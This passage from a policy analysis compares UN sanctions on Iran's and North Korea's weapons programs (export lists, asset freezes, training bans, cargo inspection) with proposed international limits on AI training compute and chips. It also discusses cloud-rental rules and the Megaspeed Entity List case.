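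The ban would also cover training runs as large as those for some models that companies have already released. Scher and colleagues use estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Their threshold would apply to new training and leave existing models in use.

The definition of an operation needs as much care as the note on heat treatment in the steel entry. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Most developers now train mainly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most of their arithmetic wouldn't count. Counting all operations equally would include that arithmetic, but it would also make the threshold easier to reach at lower precision, since an H100 does about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

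### Why a compute threshold loses its force

A given amount of compute becomes more useful every year because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less arithmetic, whereas maraging steel of a given strength is as useful to a centrifuge builder today as it was in 2006. Ho and colleagues (2024, cited by Scher and colleagues) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Later estimates differ widely.

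If the halving time is h months, a model that takes C FLOP today will take C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP now. After three years it would take

- about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a halving time of 14 months,
- about 4.4 × 10^24 with 8 months,
- about 7 × 10^23 with 5 months.

A developer could train it legally under a ban at 10^24 only in the last case. A ban at 10^25 would already fail at eight months. This is a good argument for a low threshold, although it assumes steady progress and that gains measured on today's models carry over to more capable ones.

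Miotti would have states meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and his draft states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. If the compute needed for the same model halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 14 during a delay as long as the UN's over the eighth revision of the nuclear list. Any AI list would have to update automatically or start with a large margin. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the decline in compute needed if governments could enforce the restriction.

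A training threshold can also leave out computing done after the main training run. Developers improve a model by training it further on problems with checkable answers, and a rule can count that computing toward the total, as California's does. They can also give the finished model more time to reason about each question, or have it make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one. A training threshold doesn't count this computing, even though it can noticeably improve the model's results. Someone under sanctions could also download a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it up, and train it a little further. If the rule counts only the additional training, a program could start from a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and stay far below the ban's threshold.

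Splitting a training run between sites doesn't reduce the total computation, so a well-drafted threshold still applies, but it does make the run harder to find. Ten buildings with 37 H100s each would draw about 50 kilowatts per building, which is ordinary for an office or a small factory. Exchanging model updates between sites slows training, but researchers have developed methods that exchange them much less often. Training would still be somewhat less efficient, but a determined government would probably accept that.

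### Chips rented through the cloud

A firm that can't buy chips can rent time on chips in another country. For years American rules mostly allowed this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centers there served Chinese customers who could not lawfully buy the same hardware.

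The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The list of those countries includes China, Iran and North Korea. "Large" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is

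12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips,

which agrees with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from TechCrunch.

At 35 percent efficiency, 758 H100s would take about twelve years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 44 days to reach 10^24. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the American limit and still complete a run that the draft agreement would ban. It could also rent from several providers. The American rule adds up the capacity of data centers whose networks let them share work as one system, but Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep capacity for restricted customers separate.

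The rule covers some indirect arrangements. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies when a data center's customer trains or provides models for a restricted company. If a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a banned use. The catch-all clause in the Iran resolutions had no such presumption.

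The Bureau exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Like the light-water exemption in resolution 1737, this exemption allows an ordinary use, but a data center can apply it only if it knows what its customer is running.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Bureau had the power to make the rule. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had earlier urged Congress to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered the rentals, according to the National Law Review. A UN drafter could avoid this dispute by naming rented computing power in the resolution. Resolution 1718 bans the "supply, sale or transfer" of listed goods, and arguably none of those words describes a rental. It also bans services related to the use of the goods, which might cover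 rentals, but data center owners would want clearer wording.

The November rule also requires exporters to get licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organizations.

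### Homemade chips and copied models

A ban on supplying chips can't stop a country from making its own, so a useful list would also have to cover what is needed to make them. The nuclear lists cover centrifuges and also the machine tools and special steel used to build them. For AI, the equivalents are chip-making machines, design software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The American entry covers such memory when it moves more than two gigabytes a second for each square millimeter of its area.

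Contract factories need separate rules, because they make chips to other companies' designs and may not know what a chip is for. The American rules presume that any chip from an advanced production line is a controlled data center chip. The factory can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer. It can also show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. An H100 has 80 billion. The factory estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's description. The November rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

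This part of the American system would be worth copying at the UN, since the presumption makes the honest customer supply the proof. It would achieve less against China, which already makes AI chips in its own factories, but it could remain effective for many years against a country with no advanced chip industry, such as Iran or North Korea.

Finished models are harder to control than anything on the nuclear lists. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the sanctioned program has them permanently and can make as many copies as it likes. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created an entry for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had kept them private, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026. A UN ban on transferring weights could still give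 governments a reason to punish a deliberate sale, but customs officers could do little to stop copying.

### A ban by customs code

North Korea is already under a much simpler ban on computer hardware. Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397*, adopted in December 2017, prohibits supplying the country with "all industrial machinery" in chapters 84 and 85 of the Harmonized System, which customs services around the world use to classify goods. Chapter 84 includes computers and chip-making machines, and chapter 85 includes integrated circuits. The words "industrial machinery" leave some room to argue about a laptop, but the chapter numbers have no exception for office equipment or consumer goods. If the ban is read to cover everything in those chapters, it also covers chips released years after it was adopted, such as Nvidia's H100.

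A ban by customs code doesn't become outdated as technology improves, and designers can't avoid it by keeping a chip just below a performance limit. A customs officer needs only the code on the declaration, whereas checking a chip's total processing performance (TPP) requires the officer to identify the exact model and find its data sheet. Sellers can lie about a shipment's contents under either system. Neither kind of ban covers rented chips unless the drafters add a rule about services, because renting a chip sends nothing through customs.

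The disadvantage is that the same two chapters also cover goods such as water pumps, refrigerators and telephones. According to a fact sheet reprinted by CRNTT, a Hong Kong news site, paragraph 7 as a whole, which also bans vehicles, covered about 30 percent of North Korea's 2016 imports, worth nearly $1.2 billion. The Council accepted that because it had already decided to cut off most of the country's trade. A ban this broad would be drastic against a country with an ordinary economy, where hospitals and banks depend on goods in the same chapters.

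A narrower ban could use the headings within the chapters, such as 8471 for computers and 8542 for integrated circuits, without banning the pumps. It would still block laptops and the chips used in washing machines. The Council could reverse the usual arrangement by banning everything under those headings and then exempting chips below a set TPP, up to a yearly quantity. Exporters would have to prove that a shipment was harmless, and customs officers could stop any shipment that arrived without proof. A large economy would have millions of these shipments a year, far too many for a committee to review one by one.

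## Freezing the assets of firms and people in a weapons program

Both regimes also target particular buyers, whatever they want to buy. Paragraph 8(d) of resolution 1718, reprinted in "The World and Japan" Database (2006), requires states to "freeze immediately" all funds and other economic resources on their territory that a designated person or firm owns or controls. States must also stop anyone on their territory from giving them money or other resources.

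A firm whose assets are frozen still owns them, whereas confiscation would transfer ownership to the state. The firm's bank blocks withdrawals and transfers, and can release the money if the UN later takes the firm off the list. According to the United Nations page on the North Korean measures, the freeze also covers anything else the owner could use to obtain funds, goods or services, including ships.

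A trade ban applies to goods, so an Iranian engineering firm that the Security Council hasn't designated can import office furniture. Once the Council designates the firm, a foreign furniture maker can't lawfully supply it and a bank should refuse the payment. A travel ban keeps designated people from entering other countries but doesn't freeze their money.

The UN sanctions on Iran freeze the assets only of listed people and organizations and those acting for them. The list includes Iran's atomic energy organization but not its central bank. An agency report in The Times of Israel overstates the freeze by describing it as covering the country's assets abroad.

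Paragraph 9 of resolution 1718 lets a government release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, taxes, utility bills and lawyers' fees if it notifies the sanctions committee and the committee doesn't object within five working days. Unusual expenses need the committee's approval. The Iran resolution also let banks release money for the exempt light-water reactor goods, and in 2022 the Council exempted most humanitarian aid payments from its asset freezes.

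### How names reach the list

A government can propose a name to the committee, with identifying details and an account of what the target did, but any committee member can block it. The states drafting a resolution can also put names in an annex, which the Council adopts with the rest of the text. The 41 listings annexed to resolution 1929 became binding even though Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution. Either country could have blocked all of them in the committee. A designated person can ask a UN office for removal but has no UN court to appeal to.

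Nearly all the names on the Iran list came through annexes.

| Source of the names | People | Firms and other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1737 (2006) | 12 | 10 |
| Resolution 1747 (2007) | 15 | 13 |
| Resolution 1803 (2008) | 13 | 12 |
| Resolution 1929 (2010) | 1 | 40 |
| Committee decisions (2012) | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 78 |

The North Korean freeze had no targets at first. The committee named three firms in April 2009, thirty months after resolution 1718 and only after a rocket launch. It could act quickly when the major powers agreed. On one day in March 2018 it designated 21 shipping and trading companies, 27 ships and a businessman. The list then held 80 people and 75 firms and other bodies. In January 2022 China and Russia delayed five more names that the United States had proposed.

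### Who was on the lists

The first Iranian targets included Kalaye Electric, a supplier to the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2007 the Council added Bank Sepah, which had served the missile industry. Resolution 1929 named fifteen companies belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business holdings. One was the Guard's construction company, Khatam al-Anbiya, whose subsidiaries had helped build the enrichment site at Fordow.

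The same resolution froze the assets of three companies related to the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL), the national carrier: a joint venture with an Indian line, an agency in Belgium and a regional shipping firm. IRISL itself stayed off the UN list, although the resolution is often said to have frozen its assets too. The Council only told states to make their companies vigilant when dealing with it.

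The Council first listed three North Korean organizations: the country's main arms dealer (known as KOMID), a bank that handled its money, and a trading group that bought for the military. In 2016 the Council designated the North Korean ambassadors to Egypt and Myanmar for helping KOMID. Of the sixteen people it named in December 2017, fourteen represented North Korean banks abroad. They mattered because they could open accounts even where their banks couldn't open offices.

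### Rules for banks

Over time the Council added financial rules that didn't depend on naming particular firms or people. In 2008 it called on states to be vigilant about all Iranian banks, particularly Bank Melli and Bank Saderat, but it didn't freeze either bank's assets. Each government decided what vigilance meant, and a bank could satisfy a lenient regulator by asking a few more questions about a payment.

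The North Korean rules became much stricter. According to the United Nations, states must close the branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with them, in which one bank holds an account at another to make payments in a foreign country or currency. States' own banks had 90 days from November 2016 to close their offices and accounts in North Korea. States must also expel anyone they find working for a North Korean bank, and stop transfers of bulk cash and gold that could help the banned programs, since couriers can move these without a correspondent account. In September 2017 the Council gave states 120 days to close joint ventures with North Koreans, unless the committee approved them.

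A bank applying these rules only has to establish that a customer is North Korean, but that can be difficult. In 2017 the UN panel on North Korea described Glocom, a front company with an address in Kuala Lumpur that sold military radios. Its customers and banks saw a Malaysian business, while the panel traced it to a company in Pyongyang with links to North Korean intelligence.

### Why the lists fell behind

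A target can register a new company in a few days, while the UN may need months to designate it. The committee designated Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company, in July 2014, after Panama caught one of its ships carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. The company renamed most of its fleet and moved the ships to other owners on paper. The Council did not respond until March 2016, when it froze 31 ships. Ships are easier to follow than companies because each keeps the same identification number when its name changes.

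It can also be unclear whether a freeze covers a target's subsidiaries. The UN freeze covers assets that a target owns or controls "directly or indirectly", but the resolutions don't specify how much of a company the target must own. For its own asset freezes, the US Treasury treats a firm as frozen if designated people or firms together own at least 50 percent of it, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Banks in other countries may apply a different test to the same UN-listed target.

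The Iran list is out of date. It includes Qasem Soleimani, a Revolutionary Guard general, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist, who were both added in 2007 and killed in 2020. Their names came back with the sanctions in September 2025, as the old control lists did, and the committee can't remove them or add newer firms unless China and Russia agree. National governments can update their own lists without that agreement. On the day of the September 2026 vetoes, the United States sanctioned two companies that it accused of moving digital currency for Iran, The Times of Israel reports.

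### The Entity List

For AI chips, the nearest existing model is the US Entity List, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters need a license to send a listed firm anything covered by American export law, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The firm keeps its bank accounts, its investors and the chips it already has. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides whom to list, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It can add a name by majority vote.

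Until 2025, the US Entity List applied only to the legal entities it named. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries could still buy American chips that did not otherwise need a license for export to China. The Bureau added six of those subsidiaries two years later.

The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, was meant to end this delay. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms together, whether directly or through other companies. Suppose a listed firm owns 60 percent of company B, which owns 50 percent of company C. The rule covers C, even though the listed firm's indirect share of it is only 30 percent. If the listed firm cuts its stake in B to 49 percent but keeps the right to appoint B's board, the rule covers neither company, because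 it is based on ownership rather than control.

The United States suspended the rule after six weeks. In return, China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals, according to The National Law Review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* notes that the suspension covers affiliates of listed firms in every country, so the concession to China also helped firms elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce also ends.

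Even in force, the rule would have missed much of the network around Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. On 23 November 2026 the Bureau added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. It didn't claim that they had done so, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) sets out the ownership:

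| Company | Link to Megaspeed | Would the ownership test cover it if only Megaspeed were listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix | Wholly owned subsidiary | Yes |
| Swiftdata | Parent | No, because the test runs from owner to subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Subsidiary in 2024; a Cayman Islands company was its sole shareholder by 2026 | Only if listed firms own at least half of the Cayman company |
| Apex | Alibaba subsidiary that lent to Speedmatrix, with its equipment as collateral | No, because a lender isn't an owner |

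The Bureau had to investigate these links and name the companies one by one, and may still have got some of them wrong. It listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysian officials have no record of the company, and The Business Times describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

The listing was also slow. Raj recounts in *Explained* that American investigators opened the case in 2024 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. The Bureau acted seventeen months later. Fakti.bg reports that the Bureau had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, a gap that overlaps closely with the trade truce. The truce may not be the reason, but even a government that needs no foreign consent can evidently leave a suspect off its list for a long time.

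Experts disagree about how much the listing blocks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it does almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, because the chips are made in Taiwan and the Bureau left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap mainly affects weaker chips and networking equipment. This second reading seems better. A UN freeze would avoid the question because it applies to anything of value, wherever it was made.

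### When the program already has its chips

A freeze would restrict a company that rents out computing power, such as Megaspeed, more than the Entity List does. The company could no longer collect rent for its chips, sell them or borrow against them in any country that enforced the freeze. A laboratory that trains models on its own chips would be harder to restrict this way, because a freeze normally stops owners from trading an asset but lets them keep using it. A designated person can go on living in a frozen house, and the laboratory could keep using its machines as long as it could pay to run them.

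Electricity is the most obvious bill. The 50-megawatt cluster described earlier would, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, use

50,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × $0.08 = $96,000 of power a day.

Asset freezes usually exempt basic expenses, including utility bills. An AI resolution would have to exclude power for large computers from that exemption, so that a power company obeying the freeze would have to cut the laboratory off. The laboratory's own government would also have to enforce the cutoff, which is unlikely if it supports the program.

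Chips in other countries are easier to reach. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia said it would advise data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide services to them. That goes beyond the American rule because it affects chips already installed. But it is only advice, and Malaysia is still drafting a law that would make data centers disclose their large customers and chip imports. The Council could require governments to disconnect and hold a designated firm's chips. It already requires them to impound any ship in their ports that they reasonably believe has carried banned North Korean goods.

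The target might also be a company with millions of ordinary customers and large outside investors, unlike most of the firms on the UN lists. In April 2018, the United States froze the assets of Rusal, a Russian aluminum producer, because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. Aluminum prices rose by about 30 percent in two weeks. The US Treasury repeatedly extended the deadlines for winding down business with Rusal, then lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Deripaska cut his stake in the parent company from about 70 percent to about 45 percent. A freeze on a large cloud provider could disrupt hospitals and banks that run on its servers. The Treasury could issue exemptions within days, while many exemptions from a UN freeze would need the agreement of all fifteen committee members. The Council could limit the damage by freezing only the subsidiary that trains the dangerous model, but the parent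 could then move the work to another subsidiary.

Small programs would be hard to freeze in time. A new front company could pay $2 million from an ordinary bank account to rent the computing power for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP. Even if investigators identified the company on the first day, one committee member could place a hold on its designation that lasted longer than the run.

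## Bans on specialized training and scientific cooperation

Freezing a scientist's bank account doesn't remove what the scientist has learned, so the Council also tried to keep weapons skills from reaching Iran and North Korea. From 2006, both sanctions regimes banned training tied to listed goods, such as teaching a technician to run a centrifuge. Rules on university courses and joint research came later or began as requests, and only the rules for North Korea became binding.

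### From a request to a duty

Paragraph 17 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* "calls upon" states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians in disciplines that "would contribute" to Iran's banned nuclear and missile work, without listing the disciplines. Although this was only a request, states had to report within 60 days on the steps they had taken. The Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* made the same request about North Koreans, but for disciplines that "could contribute" to such work. The Council made the North Korea measure mandatory in 2016.

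| Resolution | What it requires | Fields it names |
|---|---|---|
| 1737, paragraph 17 (Iran, 2006) | Request to prevent specialized teaching | None |
| 1874, paragraph 28 (North Korea, 2009) | Request to prevent specialized teaching | None |
| 2270, paragraph 17 (North Korea, March 2016) | Duty to prevent specialized teaching | "Advanced physics"; "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences"; "geospatial navigation"; nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering "and related disciplines" |
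| 2321, paragraphs 10 and 11 (North Korea, November 2016) | Same duty; suspension of most scientific cooperation | Adds "advanced materials science" and advanced chemical, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering |

The lists are only examples, so a government also has to block any other subject that could help the programs.

Paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* suspends scientific and technical cooperation with anyone "officially sponsored by or representing" North Korea. The state runs the universities and decides who may write to foreigners, so the suspension covers nearly every scientist in the country. Medical exchanges are exempt. A project in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing can go ahead only if the sanctions committee finds it will not contribute to the weapons programs. In all other fields, the foreign partner's government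 makes that judgment and notifies the committee in advance.

AI falls under the other subjects, unless a project concerns something like factory robots. A government could therefore approve a joint AI project with North Korea on its own judgment.

### Checks on students and laboratories

Governments apply these rules mainly through visas and export licenses. *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* (2023), from the North Korea website 38 North, describes the British and American systems. A foreign student admitted to a sensitive course in Britain needs a government certificate before applying for a visa, and the university may not teach the student the course without that certificate. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a laboratory may need a license before a visiting researcher can use it. The European Union's rule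 on North Koreans, reproduced by Better Regulation, combines the two UN lists of fields but is narrower than the Security Council's, because it covers disciplines that "would contribute" to the programs rather than those that "could".

38 North recommends that universities also check a visitor's publications and co-authors. In fusion research, for example, work on lithium-6 is a warning sign because the material is used in hydrogen bombs, while work on confining hot gas with magnets belongs to civilian energy research. A university that admits the visitor should then write a plan listing the rooms, files and topics of conversation that are off limits. Checking publications seems sensible for an established physicist, but a new graduate student has none to check.

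### Joint research that continued

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea repeatedly found scientific cooperation of this kind. According to 38 North, the panel reported joint papers in fields related to nuclear weapons and missiles, and found that the North Korean government orders students and scholars abroad to send reports home. The panel was still investigating such transfers in 2023.

One of the panel's cases concerned a UN-affiliated space science center in Dehradun, India, where North Koreans had taken courses. One of the students, Paek Chang Ho, later ran North Korea's satellite control center, and the Council put him on its sanctions list in 2013. India's foreign ministry called reports about the center "baseless and without any merit", according to The Hindu's *India rejects charge on institute’s ties with North Korea*.

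*North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is the broadest count of papers that North Koreans wrote with foreigners. It covers 1958 to April 2018, and the center flagged at least 100 of the papers as potentially useful to the military. NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) put the total at 1,304 papers, 913 of them with Chinese scientists. Much of this work was probably lawful at the time, because the data end only 17 months after the Council suspended cooperation. The totals are therefore a poor measure of sanctions violations, though they are sometimes used as one.

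A German case shows more clearly how the suspension failed. Two North Korean physicists worked at the Max Born Institute, a publicly funded laser laboratory in Berlin, between 2008 and 2012. After they went home, a colleague at the institute kept working with them by email. DW's *Despite UN sanctions, Germany did research with North Korea* (2022) counted nine joint papers between 2017 and 2020, all on basic laser physics. One of the North Koreans brought in his own students as co-authors.

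DW asked six independent physicists about the most recent paper. Three considered it harmless and three saw possible military uses. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a former member of the UN panel, thought the paper itself might not be a problem, but that years of cooperation had probably improved North Korea's general scientific ability. That sort of help is hard to control because no single paper is a clear violation.

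The institute never asked the German export control office for a ruling, so nobody assessed the cooperation. It told DW that the research ministry had never asked it to stop and that it had ended the contact voluntarily. German scientists have a constitutional right to choose their partners and subjects, and the government relied on them to report doubtful cases. But under resolution 2321, the German government should have assessed the work and notified the committee before the work continued.

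### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

The Netherlands had good reason to worry about foreign scientists. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied at Delft, worked for a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons program, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran.

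After resolution 1737, the Dutch government issued a sanctions rule in 2007 and tightened it in 2008. The 2008 version barred Iranian nationals, including those who also held Dutch citizenship, from certain nuclear sites and university courses. For a time the University of Twente turned away all Iranian applicants because it couldn't guarantee that they would never come across sensitive knowledge.

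A group of Iranians and Dutch-Iranians sued. The district court in The Hague ruled in 2010 that the restrictions were discriminatory, an appeals court agreed in 2011, and the Supreme Court rejected the government's last appeal in December 2012. The government argued that the Council had singled out "Iranian nationals". The courts held that the resolution left states free to choose how to prevent the training, so states had to respect the ban on discrimination in human rights treaties. They accepted that keeping nuclear knowledge from Iran was a legitimate aim, but found that the government had not justified treating every Iranian as a risk.

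The courts' reasoning also makes practical sense. The rule covered a Dutch-Iranian who had lived in the Netherlands since childhood, but it would have let Khan through because he was Pakistani. A check on each applicant and their field of study, like the British certificate, can catch someone like Khan and clear the Dutch-Iranian. It takes more work because officials have to review each applicant, and they could still discriminate by refusing every Iranian.

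The ruling may not protect North Korean students in the same way. Resolution 2270 orders states to prevent specialized teaching of North Korean nationals, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter take priority over duties under other treaties. Nationality is also a better guide to who poses a risk in their case, since hardly anyone leaves North Korea to study unless the government sends them. It would usually be a poor guide for an AI program, because AI companies hire engineers from all over the world.

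### North Korean AI research

38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched a database of scientific papers for about 800 technical terms. It found 161 papers from North Korea between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide, which put the country 145th of 160 countries. China had about 860,000.

North Koreans wrote many of these papers with foreigners. Their co-authors came from 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries, and about 70 of the papers involved China. Several of the Chinese universities are on the US Entity List because of links to China's armed forces. Two North Koreans worked with one scientist at a Chinese university and one at an American university on a paper that used a neural network to control electric motors in industrial robots. A 2019 paper applied machine learning to recognizing printed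 Chinese characters, and one of its authors worked at the South Korean campus of an American university, George Mason.

The count is only a rough measure of North Korea's ability. Some of the search terms are ordinary statistical methods, so not all the papers are about AI, and the database leaves out North Korea's own journals. A paper published after 2016 also doesn't prove a violation. The motor study had the same authors and Chinese grants as a paper from 2016, so the work may have finished before the suspension. 38 North found no sign that any of the cooperation had direct military uses. The 38 North study starts in 2017, so it can't show whether the suspension reduced cooperation. Some evidence from the nuclear field suggests that North Korea adapts. *Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea’s Nuclear International Collaboration Networks*, an analysis of several thousand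 papers over fifty years, found that the country changed where it looked for partners in response to sanctions and geopolitics.

North Koreans can also learn on the job. The UN panel reported that in May 2019, three software developers and two hardware developers went to work on AI products for a construction company in Shenyang, China. They came from a firm affiliated with North Korea's Academy of National Defense Science, according to North Korea Tech's *North Korean IT engineers working on artificial intelligence in China*. Checks on university admissions would not have caught this arrangement. Some North Korean workers have also gone abroad on student visas.

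### Knowledge that anyone can download

The fields of study restricted by resolution 2270 already cover some AI teaching. A graduate course on training large models could reasonably count as "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". An introductory programming course probably wouldn't, although AI engineers need one. They also need algebra, calculus and statistics, which universities teach to students of almost every science. A ban that covered all these subjects would exclude people from most technical degrees.

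Much of the more advanced material is free online, including the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research from their controls on technology. An AI list with the same exemptions would not restrict most of the field's literature. Without those exemptions, governments would have to stop their own scientists from publishing, and the papers already online would remain available.

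Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further weaken a ban on specialized training. A sanctioned AI program can examine such a model and adapt it to new tasks without a foreign partner. The model can also explain papers and correct code, so students barred from foreign universities can still learn a good deal at home.

AI developers need skills that engineers at the leading companies learn mostly by doing the work, such as keeping thousands of chips working together for months, preparing data, and rescuing a training run that starts to go wrong. The companies keep many of the details secret. An AI resolution would therefore probably achieve more by restricting jobs and research visits at large computing centers than by restricting degrees.

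Ordinary joint research gives a partner far less computing power. At the efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A university group that lent a foreign co-author eight of them would need

10^24 ÷ (8 × 2.7 × 10^21) ≈ 46 periods of 90 days,

or more than eleven years, to reach the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP. The experience of using the machines would be worth more to the co-author than the computing itself.

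### Proposals to limit AI research itself

The UN rules restrict whom scientists may teach and work with, but not what they may study. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some research everywhere, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. The ban would cover research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. It would also cover research that would make the agreement harder to verify, which might include a method for spreading one training run over many small sites.

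The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about extinction from AI, includes a version of the enforcement rules titled *Article IX*. *Article IX* requires each country to have an agency that explains the limits to researchers and punishes violations. International inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organizations, and track the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on banned topics or work in "adjacent areas". Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it.

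The surveillance of people in adjacent areas is the hardest part to reconcile with academic freedom, since they may have done nothing forbidden. Secrecy has a precedent in American law, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret even when a private citizen works it out. But when the US government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. AI researchers publish far more than nuclear weapons researchers do, and much of what they publish has ordinary commercial uses. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current course creates more.

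Another problem is the number of people inspectors would have to watch. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. Inspectors could easily track 150 people, but Luan was estimating who could lead such a project, and useful ideas come from a much larger group. The transformer paper, for example, had an intern as a co-author. The millions of papers that 38 North counted, even if many have little to do with AI, suggest that watching everyone who might find a better algorithm would mean following a large part of the world's computer scientists.

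Scher and colleagues also warn that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves. Interviews and travel records wouldn't reveal that research, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were running.

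## Inspecting cargo and stopping ships

Customs officers and navies can help enforce a ban on goods by searching shipments, but a limit on what scientists may study gives them nothing to search. Their right to search depends on where the shipment is. The Security Council eventually required states to inspect cargo in their ports if it was going to or coming from North Korea, but it never gave anyone a general right to stop ships at sea.

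### Who may board a ship

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country where its owner registered it, called its flag state. In a foreign port, the local authorities can search the ship much as they would search a warehouse. A country's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from its coast, and it must normally let foreign ships pass through them if they do no harm.

On the high seas, a merchant ship is generally under the authority of only its flag state, the country where it is registered. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty, lets a foreign warship board without the flag state's consent in a few cases, such as when the ship is suspected of piracy or has no nationality, but not because it is carrying centrifuge parts. Many owners register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, so a navy that wants to board a suspicious Chinese-owned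 ship in the Pacific may need permission from Liberia.

### The rules for North Korea

In resolution 1718 on North Korea, the UN Security Council only asked states to cooperate on inspecting cargo. In resolution 1874 of 2009, it asked them to inspect suspicious cargo on their own territory, and suspicious ships on the high seas if the flag state agreed. If the flag state refused, it had to order the ship to "an appropriate and convenient port" for a search. The Council also banned supplying fuel to North Korean ships suspected of carrying banned goods, which could force a ship on a long voyage to turn back or accept a search.

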